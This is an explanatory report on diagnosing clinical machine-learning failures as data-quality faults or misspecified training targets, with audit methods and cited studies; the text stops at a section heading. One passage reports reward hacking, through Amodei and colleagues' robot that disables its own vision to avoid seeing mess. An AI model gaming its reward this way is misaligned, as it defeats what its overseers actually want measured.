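# Distinguishing data-quality failures from misspecified objectives in clinical machine learning

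## The two failures and the question that separates them

Clinical machine learning fits statistical models to patient data and uses their output to help decide which patients to test, admit, treat first or enrol in a support programme. Most of these models take a hospital's data about a patient and return a number, usually a probability. When relying on that number diverts care from people who need it, the data may be wrong, because diagnoses never reached the record or the hospital trained the model on the wrong sort of patient. Or the data may be fine, and the model accurately predicts something other than what the clinicians wanted to know. From outside, both failures look like a low score for a patient who turns out to be sick. The hospital needs to know which one it has, because cleaning the records won't fix a model that predicts the wrong quantity, and choosing a new quantity won't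 help if staff failed to write down their diagnoses.

### How a clinical model is made

Developers start from a clinical goal, which is what the people making the decision want to know or bring about. Suppose a clinic wants to find patients with a certain chronic disease so that it can treat them early. No database identifies everyone who has the disease, because some of them have never seen a doctor about it. The developers therefore choose a training target, the quantity the model should predict, that they can get data on: whether a doctor diagnoses the disease within the next year. This target is also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The recorded label is the value of the training target as it appears in the data, here a diagnosis code in the electronic record, and it includes any errors the hospital makes in recording it.

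The model's inputs, called features, include age, blood results and past visits. During fitting, a program adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded labels. The fitted model turns a new patient's features into a score, and the clinic uses the score to make a decision, for instance by inviting everyone who scores above some threshold.

A well-documented real case from child welfare has the same structure. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that helps hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. The concern was severe maltreatment, but the training target was whether, after an investigation, the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. For a rebuilt version,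 the team had 46,503 records of investigated referrals, each with around 800 features. They fitted several kinds of model to 32,086 records and kept the other 14,417 for testing. The deployed tool shows staff a score from 1 to 20. A score of 18 or more flags the call for "mandatory" investigation, but supervisors can override the flag and did so nearly a quarter of the time.

On the test records, the best rebuilt model reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a copy of the deployed model. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. The other common check is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed values among people given the same score. Developers ordinarily compute both against the recorded label, so a model can do well on both even if its labels are wrong or it was trained to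 predict the wrong target.

### The separating question

The question that separates a data-quality failure from a misspecified objective is whether the harm would remain if the data were complete, representative and correctly recorded but the training target stayed the same. If the harm would disappear, it is a data-quality failure. If it would remain because the training target (or the reward, in systems that learn by maximising one) differs from the clinical goal, the objective is misspecified.

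An earlier version of this idea appears in AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classifies accidents by where the design went wrong. If the designer wrote down the wrong objective, harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If the objective was right, bad decisions can still come from too little data, badly curated data, or a model too simple to fit the data. The paper also describes a designer who knows how to judge the right outcome but cannot afford to do it often. This is common in medicine, where an expert panel could review every chart but the hospital can pay for only a few hundred. That is a data problem under the separating question, because unlimited expert review would remove it without changing the target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on the limits of optimisation in general-purpose AI, likewise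 treats misspecification as a separate type of error that would remain even if training fully optimised the stated objective.

Chouldechova and her co-authors use a similar question, which they call the Oracle Test. They ask which concerns about the tool would remain if an oracle could predict with perfect accuracy whether each child will enter foster care. Several did remain. Foster placement might track maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others, and the decision to investigate depends on more than the risk of placement. The test is a little weaker than the separating question, though. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restates it with an oracle that predicts the proxy label perfectly. On that reading, the test removes only the model's own mistakes, and an oracle for a badly kept record would reproduce every error in the record. This matters a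 good deal for diagnosis codes but hardly at all for foster placement, which the county can observe directly.

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher Tal (2023) argues that a mismatch between what decision makers mean by an outcome and what the labels capture persists even when the labels perfectly reflect the medical facts. Gathering more data from the same hospital would not expose the mismatch, because the process that causes it would affect the new data in the same way.

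### The error as a sum

A little algebra makes the question easier to apply. Fix a group of patients who share the same features $x$. Let $f$ be the model's prediction for them, $R$ the recorded label, $T$ the training target free of recording error, and $G$ the clinical goal on the same scale. Write $E[R|x]$ for the average of $R$ in the group, and likewise for $T$ and $G$, with every average taken over the patients on whom the clinic actually uses the model. Then

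$$f - E[G|x] = (f - E[R|x]) + (E[R|x] - E[T|x]) + (E[T|x] - E[G|x])$$

The identity holds because the middle terms cancel, and it is useful because it lets us name each part. The first bracket is the fitting part, the difference between the prediction and what the records show. The second is the recording part, the difference between the records and a faithful account of the same target. The third is the target gap. This decomposition is the reference's own, but it is close to Tal's chain of errors.

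In a group of 1,000 similar patients at the invented clinic, 20% have the disease. Doctors diagnosed 15%, but staff never entered some of the codes, so the records show the diagnosis in only 12%. The model predicts a risk of 11%, which is 9 percentage points too low. Fitting accounts for 1 point, recording for 3 and the target gap for 5. Perfect data would remove the 4 points due to fitting and recording. The other 5 would remain, because they represent 50 people who have the disease but whom no doctor diagnosed.

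Perfect data would eliminate the whole fitting part only if the model is flexible enough to follow the data. A straight line fitted to a curved relation stays wrong even with a billion records. In that case neither of the two failures causes the error, and the remedy is a better model.

The parts can also have opposite signs and cancel out. Suppose that in a second group 20% of patients have the disease and doctors diagnose 15%, but careless coding of suspected cases raises the recorded rate to 20%. A well-fitted model then predicts 20%, which is right by accident. If the team corrects the codes and retrains the model, the prediction falls to 15%. Improving the data has made the model worse for these patients, so a team that finds a recording error should estimate the target gap before correcting the error.

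The question that separates the two failures is about harm, which error does not always cause. Suppose the clinic invites every group with a predicted risk of 14% or more. Perfect data would raise the first group's prediction from 11% to 15%, so its patients would be invited and the harm would be gone, although 5 points of error would remain. By the definitions, this is a data-quality failure. If the threshold were 18%, perfect data would not be enough to get the group invited, and the failure would be a misspecified objective. The clinic would then need both better data and a new target, because a new target alone would raise the prediction only to about 16% if the fitting and recording parts of the error stayed the same size. If the clinic instead invited the highest-scoring tenth of its patients, an error of equal size in every group would not change who was invited, and only an error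 that differed between groups would cause harm.

Ordinary testing on held-back records can measure the fitting part of the sum, though such tests can go wrong. The Allegheny team found that its original test had put siblings from the same referral on both sides of the split between training and test records, which inflated the reported performance. Measuring the recording part requires an audit of the records against a better source, and measuring the target gap requires data on the goal itself, or on something closer to it than the target.

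Sometimes the goal can't be written as a single quantity. Tal notes that patients, physicians, administrators and insurers may each specify the same outcome differently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* doubts that even one person usually has a coherent set of preferences for a model to match. The target gap then has a separate value for each possible goal, and the people involved have to choose a goal before anyone can measure the gap.

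### The dispute over "label bias"

The literature also uses these terms, especially "label bias", in other senses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) applies it to almost anything that skews labels against a group, from policing concentrated in poor neighbourhoods to underdiagnosis caused by substandard care. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use it for a proxy whose relation to what it stands for differs systematically between subgroups, so a proxy that was equally inaccurate for everyone would not qualify. *ProbLog4Fairness*, a 2025 paper on modelling bias, uses the term for a noisy and biased proxy for an unobserved fair label. It reserves "measurement bias" for features, such as when job stability is measured by days worked in the past three years, which disadvantages women who took maternity leave. Tal uses "label bias" more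 narrowly than most, for the difference between the intended label and the label actually produced, for example when a test misses a disease that is present.

"Target" is also ambiguous. Several authors use it for what clinicians care about, which this report calls the clinical goal, rather than for the training target. The table matches their terms to the ones used here, using the example of an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs in order to find those who needed extra care. One row covers *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an ethical review of what health data represent.

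| Source | Name for the clinical goal | Name for what the model predicts | Verdict on cost in place of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerdan and colleagues | target variable | proxy | outcome measurement error |
| Mhasawade and colleagues | construct of interest | proxy label | label bias |
| Tal | target variable | intended label | proxy bias, within target specification bias |
| Adebamowo and colleagues | target | proxy | proxy failure |

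Researchers disagree substantively about whether a poor proxy is a kind of measurement error. Guerdan and colleagues hold that it is. They argue that every predictive model contains a measurement model, which links the available data to the thing people care about, and a prediction model, which predicts the measurement model's output. Developers who adopt a label without comment are still using a measurement model, but leaving it unstated. Guerdan and colleagues define outcome measurement error as any systematic difference between the goal and its proxy. They list it as one of five sources of "target variable bias", along with the effects of past interventions, outcomes that are visible only for some decisions, selection and confounding. This view is useful in practice because it lets developers borrow the tests of validity and reliability that social scientists have built up for things nobody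 can observe directly.

Tal resists the merger. He grants that all measurement uses proxies in a broad sense, but thinks that talking this way hides which solutions work for which problems. Using cost in place of need can be fixed by picking a better label. Other mismatches can't be fixed this way, or not completely. For example, a physician may want to know how patients would fare if they all received the same care, but the records can only show what happened under the care they got. Both kinds of mismatch are part of the target gap in the error sum, so a large gap does not by itself mean that a better label exists.

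Adebamowo and colleagues distinguish proxy failure, such as using cost to stand in for need, from label-generation failure, such as a hospital recording an untested patient as a negative. The distinction is useful for diagnosis because the first raises questions about the choice of variable, while the second raises questions about who was tested and coded.

The trouble is that cases do not arrive sorted, and the invented clinic shows why. Its 50 undiagnosed patients look like a label-generation failure to anyone who supposes that the model was meant to predict disease. To anyone who supposes that it was meant to predict diagnoses, the labels are correct and the target is at fault. The figures are the same on both readings. Only the declared target moves:

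| Part of the error | Target declared as "diagnosis within a year" | Target declared as "has the disease" |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 11 − 12 = −1 | 11 − 12 = −1 |
| Recording | 12 − 15 = −3 | 12 − 20 = −8 |
| Target gap | 15 − 20 = −5 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Total | −9 | −9 |

Perfect data remove 4 of the 9 points under the target in the left-hand column, but all 9 under the target on the right, because "perfect data" then means a correct disease status for every patient. Much of the disagreement over whether a poor proxy is measurement error is about which of these targets to use.

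In this report, the diagnosis depends on the declared target, which is what the developers said the model should predict. The person making the diagnosis first writes down that target, then asks what would change if the data about it were perfect. If the declaration is vague, it is worth making the diagnosis under both readings and reporting both results.

Developers could avoid a verdict of misspecification by declaring a lofty target, such as "need", and blaming everything else on the records. They would gain little, because the 8-point gap between the records and the disease is the same under either declaration. Someone who declares "need" while training on cost also takes on a recording error that no audit of the accounts will fix. The rule helps two people looking at the same model agree on what to call its failure, which they could otherwise argue about indefinitely.

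### Drift and distribution shift

So far the sum describes one moment. Two different things can change it over time, and clinical papers often call both of them drift.

Distribution shift is a change in patients, equipment or practice between training and use. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that predict acute coronary syndrome from heart tracings, treats it as a failure "distinct but equally important" beside the choice of target. It lists the patient population, disease prevalence, treatment, measuring technology and documentation among the things that can shift. Allegheny County had a clear case at the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania widened the category of people who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose. The first models were built on data from before the law. The tool had not caused the change, and Chouldechova and colleagues expected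 it to hurt a model of repeat referrals more than the model of foster placement. In the sum, a shift of this kind first appears in the fitting part, because the model still follows the old records and the new ones differ. Fresh, representative data would fix that, so it falls on the data-quality side of the separating question. A change of practice can also alter the target gap, so the gap is worth measuring again afterwards.

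Drift here means a gap between proxy and goal that widens as a system optimises, retrains or changes the people it acts on. (Adebamowo's paper uses the word in yet another sense, for a diagnosis code or population label that gradually stops matching what it once named.) Drift can arise through a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change behaviour or treatment and so change the data on which developers later train or judge it. The Allegheny team had this in mind when it chose foster placement as its target. Hotline staff do not decide on placement, so they could not easily bring about the outcome the score predicted.

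Another route is reward hacking, in which a system scores higher on its training reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and earns the reward by switching off its own vision.

A target gap need not widen. A model whose predictions don't affect patients or their records keeps whatever gap its developers built in when they chose the target. Better fitting brings the predictions closer to the records but leaves the gap at 5 points. Optimisation that can act on the world may do damage, but only under some conditions. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a simple model in which true value is the sum of two goods, $x$ and $y$, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy counts only $x$. If both goods start at 3, true value is 6. Some resources are still unused,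 so $x$ can rise to about 3.58 without reducing $y$, which brings true value to 6.58. After that, every increase in $x$ requires a decrease in $y$. The proxy reaches its maximum when $x$ is about 4.25 and $y$ is zero, and true value has then fallen to about 4.25.

If the system instead starts with 2 of each, worth 4, the same end point is a slight improvement. Neth also gives a case in which the proxy counts the more valuable of two things and the two trade off one for one, so maximising the proxy also maximises true value. Whether a gap widens therefore depends on where the system starts and on what it has to give up to raise the proxy. A fixed gap requires one decision about the target, while a widening gap requires repeated measurement of the goal while the system is in use.

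## Checking whether the data record what they were meant to record

The fitting and recording parts of the error sum come mostly from faults that perfect data would remove. Five of these faults are common in medicine: faulty inputs, random label error, systematic label error, samples that leave patients out, and shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label only in the training data. An auditor should check for them roughly in that order, because the later checks depend on the earlier ones. For example, comparing a model's error rates between two patient groups means little if one group has less accurate labels.

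### Wrong or missing inputs

Some faulty inputs are clearly impossible. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, give the examples of a patient with kidney stones but no kidneys and a patient aged 200. A short script will find these, but detecting a wrong reading that looks plausible requires a second measurement by a better method.

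The best-known case is the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from light passing through the skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared its readings with arterial blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter at a Michigan hospital showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) classes this as measurement bias and warns that a model trained on too few patients with darker skin may amplify the device's error instead of detecting it.

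Suppose a model uses only the oximeter reading, and four in five readings in that range come from White patients and the rest from Black patients. The model would predict a 5.2% risk of dangerously low oxygen for everyone. That is correct on average, so the model would pass a calibration check on all patients together. But the prediction is 1.6 percentage points too high for White patients and 6.5 points too low for Black patients. When the fault is in the inputs, patients with the same recorded features are not really alike, so the error has to be calculated separately for each patient group. To check for this fault, investigators can take reference measurements on a sample of patients and compare the device's error between groups.

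Schwabe and colleagues distinguish a device's systematic deviation from the scatter, or noise, in its readings. They advise that the noise in training data should resemble the noise in use, because a model trained on readings with little noise may do badly on a ward where readings are noisy.

Gaps in the inputs often carry information. In MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records, the rate at which a variable is missing correlates with the patient's diagnosis, which makes sense because doctors don't order tests for diseases they don't suspect. A model can exploit this pattern, but its predictions then depend on one hospital's ordering habits. The auditor should tabulate missing values by outcome, site and patient group. The auditor should also confirm that every input existed when the prediction was made, because late entries can reveal the outcome, as has happened with sepsis data.

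### Random label error

A label error is random if it strikes without regard to the patient's features, like a slip of the keyboard. Suppose staff flip each label with probability $e$. Among patients whose true risk is $p$, the share recorded as positive is then

$$p' = e + (1 - 2e)p$$

With $e$ at 10%, a true risk of 2% appears in the records as 11.6%, a risk of 50% stays at 50%, and a risk of 80% appears as 74%. The probabilities move towards 50% but keep their order, so a model fitted to enough of these records will still rank patients correctly. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the decision boundary between predicted positives and negatives, which can still end up in the right place when the error is purely random.

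Label errors shrink differences in risk to 80% of their true size, so the hospital needs more patients to detect them. Near a risk of 50%, detecting the same difference takes about 1.6 times as many records. Near 2%, it takes about eight times as many, because false positives far outnumber true ones. If the error rate differs between groups and the model can tell the groups apart, the errors can also distort which patients get priority. At a true risk of 10%, a group with 5% label error has a recorded rate of 14% and a group with 15% label error has a recorded rate of 22%, so the second group would get priority for no medical reason.

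Random error also distorts the measured accuracy of a good model. Take 1,000 test patients, of whom 100 are sick, and a model that gets every one of them right. If 10% of the labels in each row are wrong, the test looks like this:

| True state, and the model's answer | Recorded as sick | Recorded as healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

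The perfect model appears to be 90% accurate and to find only half of the sick patients (90 of 180), and its apparent AUROC is 0.74. With a label error rate of $e$, a model with true accuracy $a$ has an apparent accuracy of $a(1-e) + (1-a)e$, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. An accuracy of 95% would look like 90.5% in a group with 5% label error and 81.5% in a group with 15%, a nine-point disparity produced entirely by the labels. Label error can differ between groups in practice. Petersen and colleagues report a study of standard chest X-ray datasets in which label noise was generally high and worst for the oldest patients.

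Chest X-ray datasets are prone to label error because developers usually get the labels by running a program over radiologists' written reports, since labelling a hundred thousand images by hand costs too much. For *Exploring large-scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) had a radiologist review a sample of images from ChestX-ray14, one of the most widely used datasets. Labels that marked a finding as present were correct much less often than the dataset's documentation suggested, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points. Some of that error was probably systematic, since a program that misreads a phrase will misread it every time. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* recommends a careful audit of automatic labels for this reason, even though their developers have validated them overall.

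In the audit, several clinicians independently relabel a random sample of cases according to the declared target, without seeing the recorded label or the model's score. If the target is "diagnosis within a year" and a reviewer instead marks patients as sick because they look sick to her, she will count part of the target gap as recording error and overstate that error. It also helps to sample recorded positives and negatives separately and weight the results afterwards. In the invented clinic, where 12% of patients have the code, a simple random sample of 400 charts would include only about 48 coded patients, too few to estimate precisely how often the code is false.

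Reviewers disagree too, and the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each calls 10% of charts positive and they agree on 90%, that sounds impressive, but chance alone would give 82%, and kappa is only 0.44. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a 2026 editorial, argue that single-expert labels are rarely good enough. They recommend several annotators, post-mortem diagnoses where these exist, and labels that express uncertainty. A low kappa among well-informed reviewers may also mean that the target is too vague for anyone to record correctly, which no cleaning of the data will fix.

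Once the audit has estimated $e$, the accuracy formula can be solved for the true accuracy, which is the apparent accuracy minus $e$, divided by $1 - 2e$. With 10% label error, an apparent accuracy of 86% corresponds to a true accuracy of 95%. This correction fails if the model and the records are wrong on the same cases.

### Systematic label error

Suppose two groups of patients each have a true disease rate of 20%. The hospital's records capture 90% of the sick patients in group A and 60% of those in group B, so the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn 18% and 12%. More records from the same hospital will make these estimates more precise but won't correct them. If patients are invited when their predicted risk is above 14%, everyone in group A is invited and nobody in group B is.

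Ordinary testing won't reveal any of this, because the held-back records have the same fault. Petersen and colleagues give medical examples, including a heart condition that doctors underdiagnose, probably mostly in women, and racial bias in the assessment of pain.

Undertesting can make a label record the wrong thing even when nobody enters anything false. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes the common practice of taking labels from laboratory or diagnostic tests and recording every untested patient as negative. Many sepsis models do this because their definition of sepsis relies on laboratory results. One argument for the practice is that a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors test. But for untested patients, the label then records the absence of a test.

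In their notation, $y$ is whether the patient has the condition, $t$ is whether the patient had a test, and $\tilde{y}$ is the label. If $t = 1$, then $\tilde{y} = y$. If $t = 0$, then $\tilde{y} = 0$ whatever the truth. Disparate censorship means that two groups have different overall testing rates, $P_0(t) \neq P_1(t)$. This may be harmless, since a sicker group should have more tests. Undertesting compares patients at the same risk $r$. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

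$$\int_r \max\big(0,\; P_0(t \mid r) - P_1(t \mid r)\big)\, dr > 0$$

A group is undertested relative to group 0 if doctors test group 0 more readily within some range of risk. This can happen even when the two groups have equal overall testing rates, for instance if doctors overtest the undertested group's healthy members and miss its sick ones. Undertesting damages the labels only when some untested patients have the condition.

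Even then it doesn't always produce a gap in how well the model ranks the two groups. Chang and colleagues measure that gap with the AUROC inside each group and with a cross-group version, the probability that a random sick patient from one group ranks above a random healthy patient from the other. They then consider three situations:

- The groups have the same features and the same relation between features and disease. No gap appears, because a model that sees only the features can't tell the groups apart. It may still underestimate everyone's risk.
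- The features differ, so that one group is at higher risk. A gap appears if doctors undertest the higher-risk group, which contains most of the sick patients. Undertesting the lower-risk group does little to the ranking.
- The same features mean different things in the two groups, as when heart attacks present differently in women and men. A gap can appear unless, within each group, doctors miss only the sick patients at lowest risk. If they look for the wrong symptoms, they also miss patients at high risk, and the ranking goes wrong.

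A simulation supported this. Each simulated patient had ten features and was sick exactly when a score computed from them reached 5. Doctors tested everyone whose score was above a threshold and a few of the rest. In one comparison, the threshold was 5 for one group and 6.6 for the other, so the second group was undertested. The gap in cross-group ranking was 0.002 when the groups had the same average features. When the undertested group was at higher risk, the gap rose to 0.114 at the largest difference in averages simulated. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 however strict the threshold was, about the same as for a model trained on the true disease status.

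Another set of runs in the appendix is more worrying. The theorem behind these runs assumes that the model has group membership as an input. The runs used the same two thresholds and groups that differed only in testing. In theory, the cross-group gap should close with unlimited data, but at the simulated sample size it was still large, at about 0.31. The likely reason is that a model with group membership as an input can learn the doctors' testing habit directly.

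The evidence from real hospitals is weaker. Chang and colleagues examined 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients at a Boston hospital, using the MIMIC-IV database. Black patients had significantly lower testing rates for blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gases and a heart-failure marker. There was no significant difference for troponin or d-dimer, which doctors use to look for heart attacks and blood clots. These results establish disparate censorship but don't prove undertesting, because the two groups may have differed in risk. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* is better suited to detecting undertesting because it uses a matched cohort of emergency department visits, which compares similar patients.

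An auditor can do the same locally by comparing testing rates between groups, first overall and then among patients with similar features. Chart review is not enough, because reviewers can't find a disease in a chart that has no test for it and may all agree that the patient looks healthy. The decisive check is to test a random sample of patients whom doctors would not have tested. Where that is impractical, Chang and colleagues suggest statistical methods that estimate each group's testing threshold, but they consider detection an open problem when the same features mean different things in different groups.

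Switching to another label, the usual fix for a bad proxy, may not help here, because the label already corresponds to the outcome of interest but is observed at different rates. One alternative is to treat the outcome as unknown for patients without a positive label. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* does this. Its approach is only as reliable as its assumptions that the diagnosed patients are a biased sample of those with the disease and that patients who look healthier are less likely to have a diagnosis.

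Undertesting is a data-quality failure if the developers declared the disease as the target, since testing everyone would remove it. If they declared "a positive test in routine care" as the target, the records are accurate and the target is misspecified.

### Samples that leave patients out

A model trained mostly on one kind of patient may do badly on another. Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe a genetic reference database that included too few people of African ancestry, so harmless variants were misclassified as causes of heart-muscle disease. Collecting more data from the underrepresented group isn't always the right remedy, though it is the obvious one in this case.

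Petersen and colleagues discuss a study by Larrazabal and colleagues that varied the share of women in the training data for chest X-ray models. Models generally did better on a group when the training set contained more of its members. Yet for some conditions, including pneumothorax (air around the lung), the model was worse for women than for men even when trained on women alone. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue obscures part of the image. In their own study of Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, raising the share of women slightly improved results for both sexes, perhaps because the women's scans were less noisy examples of the same pattern. In the three datasets used in *Underdiagnosis bias*, models missed disease more often in several under-served groups, including Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. But the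 smallest subgroups were not consistently the worst off, so a group's size is a poor guide to whether it needs more data.

A better guide comes from splitting the error into parts. Petersen and colleagues adapt a decomposition that Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) set out in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* For each patient group,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

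If a model is trained many times on different samples, its bias, in the statistical sense, is how far its average prediction falls from the best possible prediction. Its variance is how much its predictions vary between samples. Noise is the error that even the best predictor would make, because the inputs don't determine the outcome. Having too few patients from a group can raise the bias and the variance, but not the noise.

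Learning curves help to tell these apart. The team trains the model on larger and larger samples, measures the error for each group, and fits a curve such as $\delta + \alpha n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training records and $\delta$ is the floor that the error approaches. Suppose two groups each have an error of 16% with 1,000 patients, $\beta$ is 0.5 for both, and the floors are 10% and 15%:

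| Patients from the group | Error if the floor is 10% | Error if the floor is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 16% |
| 4,000 | 13% | 15.5% |
| 16,000 | 11.5% | 15.25% |

Collecting data from more patients is worth the money for the group with the lower error floor. The other group needs better inputs, better labels or a more flexible model, but a learning curve can't show which. Because the team measures error against the recorded labels, random errors in the test labels raise the apparent floor, and systematic errors shared by the training and test data don't show up at all. The relabelling audit should therefore come before the learning curve.

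Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, automate a version of this. Their tool, AEquity, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patient data, then estimates how many examples each group needs from how the network's error falls as the sample grows. The tool needs less than a tenth of the dataset. On chest X-rays, using it to guide data collection reduced the difference in AUROC between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding.

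They also use it to choose between labels, which bears on the choice of target. Among patients predicted to have high total costs, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on the tool's scale. Among those predicted to have many chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is useful as a warning sign, but it shows only whether the selected patients resemble one another, so a label could pass the test and still have little to do with who needs care.

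Whatever the remedy, the basic check is to report error rates for each patient group, on labels that have passed the audit, because overall figures can hide differences between groups. Kulkarni and Visweswaran cite a study of 56 algorithms for detecting abnormal heart rhythms that found a 39% difference in accuracy between Black and Asian patients despite similar aggregate results.

### Shortcuts

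A model will use any feature that predicts the label, including ones with no medical connection to it. A model that relies on such features can appear to perform excellently on data from a single hospital.

Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-back images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. The model did better on the first two sites because the source of an image helped predict pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, and a network could identify which of the two had produced an image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave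 an AUROC of 0.861.

A model may perform worse at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut, or because the patients or the labelling differ. To test for a shortcut, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, and then so that it was ten times as common at one as at the other. The imbalance improved results on those hospitals' own images but not on images from Indiana, which is good evidence that the model was using the hospital as a cue.

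Shortcuts also occur in ordinary tables of patient data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted stroke. None of these is medically relevant to stroke, but they indicate that a person sees doctors often, so the model may do worse for people who don't.

The main check is external validation, which means testing the model on data from hospitals that contributed no training data. Cabitza and colleagues complain that many studies test only on patients held back from their own data. An easier check is to train a second model to guess the hospital, scanner or ward from the inputs. If it succeeds and the outcome rate varies between sites, the clinical model could use the site as a shortcut, though it may not be doing so. Balancing the outcome rates across sites, as Zech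 and colleagues did, then shows whether performance depended on the shortcut. Under the separating question, a shortcut is a data-quality failure when representative data would break the link between the cue and the label.

### What the METRIC framework covers

An auditor who wants a longer list can use METRIC, which groups 15 dimensions of data quality into five clusters. To develop it, Schwabe and colleagues screened 2,362 studies, kept 62, and reduced the 383 data-quality terms they found to these dimensions.

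| Cluster | Dimensions | Faults it can help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | device error, human-induced error, completeness, source credibility | bad readings, wrong labels, missing values |
| Timeliness | timeliness | labels based on outdated codes or criteria |
| Representativeness | variety, depth of data, target class balance | patients or outcomes with too few examples |
| Informativeness | understandability, redundancy, informative missingness, feature importance | duplicate records, tests missing for a reason |
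| Consistency | rule-based, logical and distribution consistency | impossible values, hospitals whose data look different |

The framework lists things to be aware of but provides no measurements or pass marks. Readers short of time could start with the three dimensions within representativeness, along with human-induced error, feature importance and distribution consistency, which Schwabe and colleagues expect to matter most.

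An audit using METRIC could miss undertesting. METRIC counts missing values, but an untested patient stored as negative has no missing value, and its definition of noisy labels covers only labels that humans provide. To detect this, an auditor would have to know how the developers constructed the label.

METRIC also doesn't cover whether the model is predicting the right thing. It is used to assess whether a dataset suits "a specific and known purpose", and none of its 15 dimensions covers how the developers turned that purpose into a training target. A hospital's billing records could do well on all of them and still be used to train a model that directs extra care to the patients who cost the most. The first stage of the bias checklist that describes the stroke model does include the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering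 it requires evidence about the clinical goal, which even a flawless record of the target doesn't provide.

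## Checking whether the training target matches the clinical goal

After the records, the auditor turns to the training target. The check has five steps:

1. Write down the clinical goal in a sentence that names the decision, such as "find the patients who most need extra nursing support over the coming year".
2. Write down the training target exactly as the code defines it, including the period it covers and the patients it leaves out.
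3. Find a measure of the goal that the developers did not use as the label.
4. Among patients with the same score, compare patient groups on the recorded target, and then on the measure of the goal.
5. Retrain the model on another target with the same data, and see whether it selects different patients.

The measure of the clinical goal has to be unaffected by whatever might have distorted the training target. The number of clinic visits would be a poor check on a model that predicts costs, because a patient who can't get to a clinic has few visits and low costs, however ill she is. The measure should also be unaffected by the decision that the model informs. If a support programme improves the health of the patients it enrols, high scorers will look less needy afterwards than they were when the model scored them.

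The fourth step applies calibration twice. Let $s$ be the score, $A$ and $B$ two groups of patients, $R$ the recorded target and $M$ the measure of the goal. The auditor tests whether

$$E[R \mid s, A] = E[R \mid s, B] \quad\text{and}\quad E[M \mid s, A] = E[M \mid s, B]$$

Because $M$ can be in different units from the score, this test works where the three-part error sum, which needs a common scale, does not. Assuming the records have already passed their audit, the results point to different faults:

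| Recorded target at equal scores | Measure of the goal at equal scores | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Same in both groups | No difference between these groups, though the target may be wrong for everyone |
| Same | Different | The target |
| Different | Same | A poor fit that happens to offset a target gap |
| Different | Different | A poor fit, perhaps with a target gap as well; improve the fit and test again |

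If the training target differs from the clinical goal by the same amount in every group, none of these comparisons will show it. To check for this, the auditor can calculate what share of the total need the top-scoring patients account for, and whether the top-scoring patients under a model trained on another target would account for more.

### Predicting costs to find the sick

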